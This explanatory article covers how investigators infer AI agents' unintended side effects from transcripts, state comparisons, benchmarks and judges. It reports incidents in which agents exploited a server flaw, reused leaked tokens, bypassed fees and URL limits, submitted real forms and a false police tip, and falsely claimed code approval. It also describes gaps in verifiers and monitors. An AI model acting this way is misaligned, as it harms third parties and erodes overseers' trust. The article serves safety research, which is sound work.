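# Inferring an AI agent's unintended side effects from its observable outputs

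## What is an unintended side effect, and what can an investigator see of it?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, editing files, querying databases or filling in web forms. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task neither required nor authorised. Many side effects are trivial, such as a temporary file that nobody deletes. Others harm people or organisations that had nothing to do with the task, and an investigator then has to work out what happened, usually from an incomplete record. This is like investigating an accident, except that the agent may have written out its reasoning as it worked, and that reasoning may or may not reflect why it acted.

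A case from the summer of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information about unsolved homicides. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal points out that the page described no suspect. The agent left the optional name and contact fields blank.

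Anthropic had set the agent to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and nobody had asked it for a tip. According to the company's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

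The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached the investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months later, and stopped the automated testing process that had sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to the department's statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police searched the site's tip records and found the submission only after that, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic had meanwhile read the transcript. A transcript is the record of a run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it contains the instructions, the agent's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Anthropic's interpretation was that Claude seemed to be producing example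 content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but the company added that further analysis might change this view.

An investigator of such a case has to determine whether harm occurred, what caused it, and whether the agent was aiming at it. In the Philadelphia case, the police and Anthropic each held only part of the evidence. The police had held the tip since July and knew what became of it, but because it was anonymous, they had little reason to connect it to an AI company. Anthropic could identify the cause from the transcript, but not whether a detective had later lost a day to the tip. Anthropic also had a plausible reading of the agent's aim, which the police had no way to judge. Whether harm occurred can itself be hard to decide. No investigator wasted any time, yet the department still objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person" who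 knew something about a killing.

### The other cases in Anthropic's report

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The review started with cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later extended it to search tests that run on real websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

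In one case, the agent, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to run a scientific analysis with a university's public tool, but the tool returned an error. The agent looked around the site, found a script with a basic security flaw, and finished the calculation by using the flaw to run its own commands on the university's server.

Two further cases involved forms. An unreleased research model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that the form submissions were 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website,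 none of which the department processed. Anthropic says it chose not to name the organisations involved, so this detail deserves some caution.

Other cases involve access. Claude Mythos 5 sought data from a local government's property map to work out where someone had taken a photo. The map's settings file, which the site sends to every visitor's browser, contained working access tokens (strings that a server accepts as proof of permission), and the agent used them to query the server directly. While working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics question, the same model obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and pulled data that the agency charges for. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 also needed data from a site that requires visitors to accept its terms, and had an application on the site accept them. Several models used free link-shortening services to get around Anthropic's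 limit on the length of web addresses in its fetch tools.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. The police account supports that judgement for the tip. For most of the other cases, outsiders have only Anthropic's word. For example, someone who doesn't know which university was involved can't ask its administrators what happened to their server.

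### Unintended by whom?

An effect can be unintended in two senses, and either can hold without the other. It can be unintended by the people involved, meaning that neither the developer nor the user wanted it. It can also be unintended by the agent, meaning that the agent was not aiming at it. An agent aims at an effect if the prospect of that effect is part of why it chooses an action, so that without that prospect it would do something else. This definition makes no claim about inner experience.

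The standard example of the gap is an agent that cheats on a test, deliberately looking for the answer key when its developer wanted it to solve the problems. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal criterion of success in a way that defeats the point of the task. iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) places the October cases in this family, which seems right for several of them. Mythos 5, for example, deliberately went around the state agency's fee to get the data, which Anthropic did not want. Haiku's repeated form submissions seem different. If Haiku really expected another page, then neither it nor Anthropic intended those submissions.

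Whether Haiku intended the Philadelphia tip depends on how the act is described. Haiku meant to submit the form, and nothing suggests that it clicked by accident. Anthropic's reading is that it did not mean to mislead the police. An investigator therefore has to specify whether the question is about the click, the false statement or any police time wasted before asking if the agent intended it.

It can also be hard to decide what was "authorised". Haiku's tip probably still counts as a side effect even though Anthropic's list of prohibitions did not mention forms, because permission to submit forms would not include permission to invent a witness. But if Haiku had signed up for a shop's newsletter under a made-up name, reasonable people might disagree about whether the task covered it, and more logging would not settle the disagreement.

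### End, means, by-product, accident

An agent can be related to a harm in four ways. First, the harm may be the agent's goal. For example, an agent might send the police a false tip because it wants them to chase the wrong person. None of the October cases looks like this.

The harm may be a means to completing the agent's task. Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server to get the calculation done, and the calculation would have failed if the commands had failed.

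A foreseen by-product is a harm that the agent expects, has no use for, and accepts. For example, an agent might copy a large public database page by page, expecting this to slow the site for everyone else. The slowdown doesn't help with the copying, but the agent goes ahead anyway. An unforeseen accident is a harm that the agent did not expect. Anthropic describes Haiku's wait for a confirmation page that never came as this kind of accident.

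Harm that an agent seeks as an end or uses as a means is *goal-directed harm*. By-products and accidents are *incidental harm*, whether or not the agent foresaw them. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent's plan would still have worked if the harm had not happened. Formal tests of intention make this question precise. The plan would have failed if the university's server had refused the commands, so the intrusion was goal-directed. The tip ended up in a spam folder, and as far as anyone can tell, this didn't make Haiku's task of performing an example task on a page any less complete. That fits Anthropic's reading but doesn't prove it, because an agent that did want to mislead the police could have done exactly the same things under the same instructions.

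How to prevent a harm from recurring depends on whether it was a means, an accident or a foreseen by-product. If it was a means and the developer blocks one way of causing it, the agent has a reason to look for another, and a persistent agent tends to do so. If it was an accident, a clearer form or a more accurate tool may be enough. If it was a foreseen by-product, the agent already had the information it needed, and the developer has to change how much weight the agent gives to other people's losses.

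Real cases do not always fit under one heading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) deals with four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. One of the two recurring faults that Anthropic identified is "recklessness", which it explains as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. That covers both harm as a means and harm as a foreseen by-product. In one incident, Mythos 5 made malware that gave it access to a company's live database. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the agent had never targeted this company and did not know that it existed until the malware gave it access. The malware was presumably meant to get into somebody's system, but the agent did not foresee that it would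 be this company's. The agent had also repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, where there would have been nobody to harm. Much of the dispute about intent is over how much weight to give such statements.

### From a partial record back to what happened

The inference problem has a simple form. Let *h* be the full history of a run: everything the agent computed and did, and everything that changed as a result. The investigator never has *h*. What the investigator has is a record *r*, the part of the history that somebody's logging happened to capture. The quantity of interest is the probability of harm given that record, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful histories that remain possible:

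$$P(\text{harm} \mid r) = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{harmful}} P(h \mid r)$$

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the way to calculate it:

$$\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid r)}{P(\text{no harm} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{harm})}{P(r \mid \text{no harm})}$$

The first factor on the right is what the investigator believed before looking at this run. The second compares how often harmful and harmless histories produce a record like this one.

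A variation on the university case has two possible histories. In one, the analysis tool works and returns 4.71, which the agent reports. In the other, the tool fails, and the agent runs its own commands on the server without authorisation, obtains 4.71, and reports it. The unauthorised commands count as the harm. If the record contains only the final answer, it is the same in both histories, so the second factor equals 1. An investigator who thought beforehand that 1 run in 100 included such commands should still think so.

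Suppose the investigator also has a log of the agent's web requests, and that requests to out-of-the-way parts of the university's site occur in every harmful run and in 5% of harmless ones, because agents sometimes browse the help pages. For a run with such requests, the second factor is 20, and the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 17%. That is a good reason to look closer, but the odds are still about five to one that the run was harmless. These numbers are invented. In practice, an investigator has to estimate the starting figure of 1% by checking many other runs.

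The same reasoning applies to the agent's aim. Haiku could have wanted to deceive the police and the words on the Philadelphia form would have been the same, and a truthful human witness could have typed them too. Entrepreneur read the tip as an apparent attempt to blow the whistle on a killing, while Anthropic, which had the transcript, read it as sample text. Both readings fit the form, so an investigator who has only the form cannot tell which is right.

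### What each kind of record leaves out

Investigators work with about seven kinds of record, and rarely have all of them for the same run.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | The agent's closing answer or report | How the agent got there, and anything it did not mention |
| Actions | The tool calls as the agent sent them | What each call set off at the other end |
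| Tool results | The pages, data and error messages that came back | Effects that produce no message, and whatever happened after the run |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers | Influences on the action that the model did not write down |
| Environment state | The condition of files, database rows and accounts at a given moment | Who made a change, changes that someone undid in between, and mere reading or copying |
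| Network logs | Addresses, times and amounts of traffic | Usually the content, if the traffic was encrypted, and the reason for it |
| Reports from those affected | Damage that somebody noticed | Damage that nobody noticed, and often its source |

Environment state can miss a side effect, even though it seems like the most solid evidence on the list because it consists of facts about the world rather than anything the agent wrote. When Mythos 5 pulled the state agency's data without paying, the agency lost a fee, but the database itself presumably didn't change, so comparing it before and after would have shown no difference.

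The chain of thought is one of the few records that bear directly on the agent's aim, but it is the hardest to trust. Anthropic warns, as iXBT reports in Russian, that a model's explanations of its actions are not enough to establish its motives reliably. This warning also applies to the company's account of the tip. The interpretation that Haiku was only producing example content comes partly from the transcript, but also from the task, which called for example content. The evidence from the task would hold even if the agent's reasoning were worthless as evidence.

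Those affected can report a side effect only if somebody notices it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records for 81 days without knowing there was anything to report, and they called Anthropic's delay "unacceptable". Since 9 October, Trump administration officials have said that AI companies must notify affected parties of incidents involving their models, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. If companies comply, more victims will know to check, but the companies still have to find the incidents first. Accounts differ slightly even in a well-documented case. The police date Anthropic's notice to 7 October, but ITmedia dates it to 8 October.

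Investigators can compare the records to fill gaps in each one. Explaining the tip required the transcript for the cause and the police records for the outcome. All of this assumes that the records are intact and that nobody, including the agent, has altered them.

### Recall and false positives

When a company runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, no one can read every transcript. Investigators therefore use scanners, which are automated checks that search transcripts for a given behaviour using either fixed rules or a language model. Two numbers measure how well a scanner works. *Recall* is the share of real cases it finds, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

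Suppose an agent did harm in 20 of 10,000 runs. A scanner flags 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 200 of the 9,980 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of about 2%. Even at these rates, only 18 of the 218 flagged runs, or about 8%, are harmful, because harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones. An investigator who reads only the flagged runs will also miss the other two harmful runs.

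A better second check can remove false alarms. Missed cases are the worse problem, because calculating recall requires the true number of cases. The example assumed that number was 20, but in real investigations nobody knows it, so investigators rely on the cases they already know. Anthropic built tools to detect and block the behaviours in its October report, and when it tested them on the reported cases, they blocked every one. However, the builders presumably knew those cases while developing the tools. A test on cases that someone else had found and withheld from the builders would be much more informative.

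Recall also depends on what the scanner's designers thought to look for. A scanner built from Haiku's list of prohibitions would search for logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions. It might well have missed the Philadelphia tip, which involved none of the first four and counts as a destructive submission only if a false statement to the police is destructive. A scanner also can't find anything in a transcript it never receives. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident because that run's transcript was not among them.

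## How can side effects be found by comparing the state of the environment?

The simplest way to look for side effects is to record the state of the environment before and after a run and compare the two. Investigators then don't have to rely on the agent's own account, which is often missing. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents tasks with hidden hazards on nine kinds of database. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing its report.

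Suppose a bookshop asks an agent to mark order 42 as shipped, and the agent works from 11:50 p.m. until ten past midnight. It marks the order as shipped. It also overwrites the delivery address on order 57, which has nothing to do with the task. An investigator who has a copy of the database from before the run and another from after it can have a program list everything that differs:

| Item | Before | After |
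| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 42, status | packed | shipped |
| Order 42, last edited | Monday, 9:14 a.m. | Monday, 11:58 p.m. |
| Order 57, delivery address | 8 Mill Lane | 3 Station Road |
| Order 12, location | current orders | archive |

The next step is to remove the changes that the task required. These are the new status of order 42 and the new "last edited" time, which nobody asked for but which the database updates with every edit. That leaves two differences. The new address on order 57 is the side effect. Order 12 moved because the shop's software archives old orders every midnight. The list doesn't show which of these two changes the agent caused, so the investigator has to know about the midnight job and rule out that the customer changed the address on order 57 through the shop's website at 11:55.

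This check has two parts, which *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) explains using terms from computer science. The *postcondition* is that the requested change happened, and the *frame condition* is that everything else stayed as it was. The postcondition is usually easy to write down because the task states it. The frame condition covers the rest of the database, and people can disagree about where it begins. One task in the database study told agents to remove everything not on a list of tables in use, and the list left out a backup copy of the orders. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent data loss, the agent destroyed only that backup, either in this task or in one about freeing disk space. Comparing states reveals the missing backup immediately, but doesn't show whether an instruction to remove everything else authorised the deletion.

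In a large database, checking only a sample of the records takes less work. Kaya and colleagues marked every 50th record as one that the shop must keep for legal reasons, and identified each marked record by a fingerprint calculated from its original contents. Because the fingerprint covers only the original fields, an agent can legitimately add a new field without setting off an alarm. This method is good at detecting mass deletions but much worse at detecting a single mistaken edit, such as the wrong address on order 57, because an edit to a random row has only a 1 in 50 chance of hitting a marked one.

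### What would have happened anyway?

The trouble with order 12 lies in the baseline, the state against which the investigator measures change. Researchers first met this problem while trying to train agents to avoid side effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. The designers could penalise breaking vases, but they can't list everything the robot might damage. Penalising "change to the environment" in general seems a natural alternative, but it requires a definition of change.

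Amodei and colleagues point out that defining side effects as distance from the initial state gives an agent a reason to resist all change, including changes made by people. They suggest instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. But being passive isn't always well defined, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The result also depends on how the state is described, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or always changing.

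Later work distinguishes three baselines, which treat the midnight job differently. The *starting state* is the database as it was at 11:50 p.m. Comparing against this baseline wrongly counts the archiving of order 12 as an effect of the run. It can also miss the agent's interference. If the agent had disabled the midnight job, order 12 would have stayed where it was, and its location would have been the same before and after the run.

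The *inaction baseline* is the state the database would have reached by ten past midnight if the agent had done nothing. Order 12 would have moved to the archive anyway, so its move no longer counts as a difference, but the address on order 57 still does. If the agent had disabled the job, order 12 would now show up as a difference.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent had already done. This comparison again excludes order 12, and it shows the wrong address at the step where the agent wrote it.

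| Baseline | The job archives order 12 | The agent disables the job and order 12 stays | The agent changes order 57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Counts as an effect | Order 12 shows no difference | Counts |
| Inaction | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Stepwise inaction | Does not count | Counts, if the comparison runs past midnight | Counts, at the step of the edit |

The stepwise version is meant to remove an incentive that can arise in training for an agent to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt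 to avoid further penalties, which the paper calls *offsetting*. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only once, when it rescues the vase, so it gains nothing by putting it back.

Offsetting matters much less to an investigator, because the run is over and nobody is penalizing the agent for each step. The task required rescuing the vase, so the investigator doesn't count that change as a side effect. The plain inaction baseline therefore seems better for finding side effects, while the stepwise baseline is useful for tracing an effect to a particular action, which needs its own causal tests. In a test environment, an investigator can approximate the inaction baseline by running an identical copy of the environment without the agent. This works for scheduled jobs but works badly for a live shop, because the copy would also need the same customers doing the same things.

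Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, the car would crash if the agent did nothing, so by this comparison, an agent that spills coffee in the car causes no damage beyond what the baseline contains.

### Measuring how much an agent changed

In a list of differences, a changed timestamp and a deleted table each take up one line, so the list doesn't show which change matters more. Two formal measures from the training literature are meant to estimate how much a change matters without anyone specifying what is valuable.

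*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, counts lost options. It starts from how easily an agent in state $x$ could get to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of acting, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. The measure then compares the current state $c$ with the baseline state $b$. For each of the $n$ possible states $y$, it takes the drop in reachability, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results:

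$$\text{Loss}(c;b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big\{0,\; R(b;y) - R(c;y)\big\}$$

The row for order 57 and a backup of that row can each be present or absent, which makes four states. In the baseline state, both are present. If the agent deletes only the row, it can restore it from the backup and still reach all four states. The penalty is then 0 with $\gamma_r = 1$, which ignores how long reaching a state takes, and about 0.005 with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and one step per deletion or restoration. If the agent deletes both the row and the backup, it can never reach the other three states, and the penalty with $\gamma_r = 1$ is 3/4.

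*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, asks how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, which need not have anything to do with the task. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward, with later reward discounted, that the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

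$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the agent trains on its ordinary reward $R$ minus a scaled version of this penalty:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent should be. $\text{Scale}(s)$ can be the total reward the agent could collect under the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now, so that the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units of reward.

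The two measures differ in whether they count gains. Suppose the agent in the bookshop gives itself administrator rights. It can now reach more states and has lost none, so relative reachability is 0. Attainable utility preservation counts the change, because the agent can now better pursue at least some of the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues chose absolute change for this kind of reason. A measure of losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch, because doing so preserves the agent's options.

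Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The full version passed all five, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. They attribute the difference mainly to the choice of baseline and the use of absolute change, and expect that relative reachability would pass with the same choices. In one of these worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the approach by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

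Both measures were designed to penalise agents during training, and they are currently of little use to an investigator because they require a model that predicts the results of each action, including doing nothing. Nobody has such a model for a real website. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator and calculated reachability between every pair of states, which they say is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. Turner and colleagues also tried a version that learns without a model, but it failed the off-switch test, in which the harm appears only after a delay.

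An investigator can, however, test one kind of reachability directly by trying to restore the earlier state. After each mistake, Kaya and colleagues attempted a recovery with the database's own tools and counted only the loss that remained. With default settings, the permanent loss of marked records ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had cleared the log from which an operator might have rebuilt the data. Still, the same mistaken command can be reversible in one database and cause permanent loss in another, even though a list of differences would look the same in both.

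### How benchmarks check for collateral damage

Benchmark designers can compare states under nearly ideal conditions because they build the environment and know what each task requires. AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, gives agents simulated everyday apps and grades them with tests on the resulting database changes. Abrich describes a task in which the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed, confirm that the agent did not edit or delete existing requests, and compare the amount of each new request with the amount expected for its recipient.

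Abrich looked for gaps in these tests by deliberately spoiling correct runs. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which he left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, but they passed 39 of the 48 in which he repeated the last write. In 33 of those 39, the repeat apparently changed nothing, since the app recorded no additional write. In the other six, it did damage, such as asking a coworker for the same money twice. The dinner tests never counted the new requests, and matching them by recipient merged the duplicate with the original. Adding one check on the number of new records caught all six without rejecting any correct run.

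Abrich found a different gap in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Its form check relies on a script in the page that sets a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When he ran the check only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which he had filled in an extra field.

Abrich wrote these edits after reading the tests' source code, so the counts don't indicate how often agents make such mistakes or how often the tests miss them. The duplicate payment request is plausible, though, because agents sometimes repeat a write when they can't tell whether the first one worked. In AppWorld's own baseline results, 29 failed runs sent the same payment request twice. Three published training methods that draw on AppWorld tasks would give the duplicate full reward, so training on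 that task wouldn't discourage it.

Another way to check the frame condition is to write down what the agent may change and treat any other write as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, SABench, with 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. If $W(\tau)$ is the sequence of successful writes in a transcript $\tau$, collateral damage is

$$CD(\tau) = \text{set}(W(\tau)) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

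where $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the writes that the user authorised and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains bookkeeping, like the "last edited" time on order 42. The benchmark takes the writes from the agent's tool calls instead of comparing two copies of the environment. It can therefore name the action behind each violation, but it depends on a complete record of those calls. Since the formula uses a set, it also seems to share AppWorld's blind spot: an authorised reply that the agent sends twice appears in the set only once.

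Across 11 models tested on SABench, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorised write, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The second figure falls to 4.1% when ambiguous tasks are excluded, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject. On those tasks, the benchmark treats any write before a clarifying question as a violation and automatically counts the goal as achieved. SABench measures breaches of permission rather than harm, and people don't always agree on what was permitted. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the writes. They reached a majority verdict on 78, which matched the benchmark's on 72, but reached no majority on some others.

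Rates like these depend heavily on the tasks. Kaya and colleagues report that every model took harmful actions at a rate above 54% on SABER, a benchmark that scores coding agents on the final state of their workspace. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the rate of side effects in ordinary use.

### A judge that inspects the environment

Tests like AppWorld's can catch only what their designers thought to specify. A more flexible option is to give a language model read access to the environment and let it look for harm. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared three language-model judges in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. One judge saw only the transcript, another had only tools for inspecting the environment state, and the third had both. All three used the same model and the same definition of harm.

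The comparison covered two environments from DecodingTrust-Arena, a platform for testing agents with harmful instructions, and a benchmark called OS-Harm. In the first environment the agent worked on files through a command line, and in the second it used a browser. The results for confirmed harms were:

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Transcript judge | State judge | Either judge | One judge with both records |
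| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

In the first two environments combined, the transcript judge found 53% of the harms and the state judge found 91%. Flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm raised this to 94%. The transcript judge did especially badly in the browser, perhaps because a mouse click, unlike a typed command, doesn't show what it does. On OS-Harm, neither judge was clearly better, and combining their verdicts raised recall from 67% to 77%.

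How much these figures mean depends on how Setia and colleagues confirmed the harms. For the files and the browser, they used a separate check that had administrator access to the environment and did not rely on the judges. This is strong evidence that the damage was there, but weaker evidence that the agent caused it. In one case, the network settings already contained the malicious entries before the run. All the judges that inspected the environment noticed this, but the check still recorded a harm by the agent, so the starting-state problem also affected the reference answers used to score the judges.

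OS-Harm's human annotators worked from the transcripts, so they could have missed harms that were visible only in the environment. If the state judge correctly flagged such a harm, its answer would have been counted as a false alarm. The comparison on OS-Harm may therefore be somewhat biased against the state judge.

A bigger limitation is that most of these harms were not unintended side effects. In the files and browser tests, the agent was mostly carrying out harmful instructions, such as copying private data. Of the 61 harms on OS-Harm, 41 came from users who asked for something harmful, 12 from malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data, and only eight from the model's own misbehaviour. The transcript judge found four of those eight and the state judge found three, but eight cases are far too few to show which judge is better at finding side effects.

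Combining the two verdicts increases recall but also raises more false alarms. On OS-Harm's 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge wrongly flagged 6, and the combination wrongly flagged 15. Suppose these rates held for 10,000 runs, of which 100 were harmful. The transcript judge would find 67 of the harmful runs and wrongly flag about 690 others, while the combination would find 77 and wrongly flag about 1,730. Whether finding ten more harmful runs justifies about a thousand more false alarms depends on how bad the harms are and who has to read the flagged runs.

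The other two environments do little to improve this estimate. In the browser, neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs. The files environment had almost no harmless runs to test.

In all three environments, a single judge with both records found slightly fewer harms than the combined verdicts of two judges who each had one record. The gap was only one or two cases outside OS-Harm, but one would expect the single judge to do at least as well because it had all the evidence. Setia and colleagues also write in their abstract that this judge missed more harms than the state judge, but their own counts show this only in the browser, where the difference was one case.

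Their evidence about how the judges worked is more convincing. On OS-Harm, the state judge made an average of 18.5 evidence-gathering tool calls per run. The judge with both records, which had already read an account of what happened, made 7.4 with the same budget. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) documents a related failure in judges that inspect an environment after receiving a hint about the answer. In 75% of the cases where a hint turned Claude Opus 4.6's verdict from right to wrong, the model investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then overrode it to agree with the hint. A transcript might act as a similar hint, so more tool calls alone might not fix the problem.

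It therefore seems better to keep the judges' verdicts separate and have a person read the runs on which they disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges disagreed on 24 of 147 runs, and 14 of those 24 were harmful. That is a manageable number to read and a good yield, but this approach wouldn't catch the 14 other harms that both judges missed.

### What comparing states misses

Comparing states won't reveal what an agent only read, such as the data that Mythos 5 pulled from a state agency without paying, though reading can still matter a great deal. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database table, and in 24 of 4,032 trials an agent read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had refused one of its commands. Disclosure is easier to catch when it goes through an application that keeps records. An email to the wrong person leaves a copy in the sent messages,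 where an investigator can check the address. If the agent puts the same information into a web request, the database may contain no trace of it.

The comparison also covers only the systems the investigator can copy. When Mythos Preview ran its own commands on a university's server, comparing Anthropic's test environment before and after might well have shown nothing unusual. About half of the SABench runs with collateral damage included a write that other people could see, such as a message to a customer. The sender's database records that the message went out, but not what the customer did next.

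Comparing two copies of the environment misses any effect that appears after the second copy is taken. In one of the file cases, which involved recording a user's keystrokes, the effect had not yet appeared when the state judge checked. Waiting longer before taking the second copy helps, but other people and scheduled jobs keep changing the environment in the meantime, so the list of differences includes more changes unrelated to the agent.

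A missing "before" copy can also hide side effects. The state judge missed one deletion because it couldn't distinguish a file the agent had removed from one that had never existed. The transcript contained the delete command, and the judge with both the transcript and the state found the harm.

Finally, an agent can cause harm and then reverse the change. If it deletes the bookshop's orders table, notices the mistake and restores the table from a backup, the copies from before and after may match exactly, even though customers could not place orders for ten minutes. Taking copies more often would make this easier to catch, as would counters like the ones AppWorld keeps for each table, which go up whenever a write adds, changes or removes a row and don't go down when a later write reverses it. An investigator who finds a counter higher than expected can infer that there were extra writes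 between the copies, but needs a log of individual writes or the agent's transcript to find out what they were.

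## What can be learned from reading an agent's transcripts?

A transcript contains much of what a comparison of states leaves out. If an agent deletes the bookshop's orders table and later restores it, the transcript contains both commands. It also shows what the agent read, which of its tool calls failed, and what it told people about its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding agents in real use that merged code into a project's main version without permission and falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The merge would show up in the project's files, but an investigator would probably need the transcript to learn that the agents had made up the approval.

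The difficulty in reading transcripts is the amount of text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a case study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged that length, one person reading full time would need more than two years to read them all. Investigators therefore read some of the transcripts themselves and use scanners to search the rest.

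### From a question to a scanner

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe how researchers currently analyse transcripts. The investigator decides what the analysis is for, collects the transcripts in a database, reads some of them, and turns the original question into specific signs that a scanner can look for. The investigator then builds the scanner, tests it against human judgements, and uses the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out the same steps more briefly. Some of the advice comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had built a language-model tool to search its own test transcripts for cheating, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains.

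In the guide's running example, an agent did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Reading some of the low-scoring transcripts showed that the agent sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. This narrowed the question from why the score was low to how often the agent refused. The researchers first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but others contained none of those words, so they switched to a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories. One was "indirect refusal", in which the agent avoids the task without openly refusing it.

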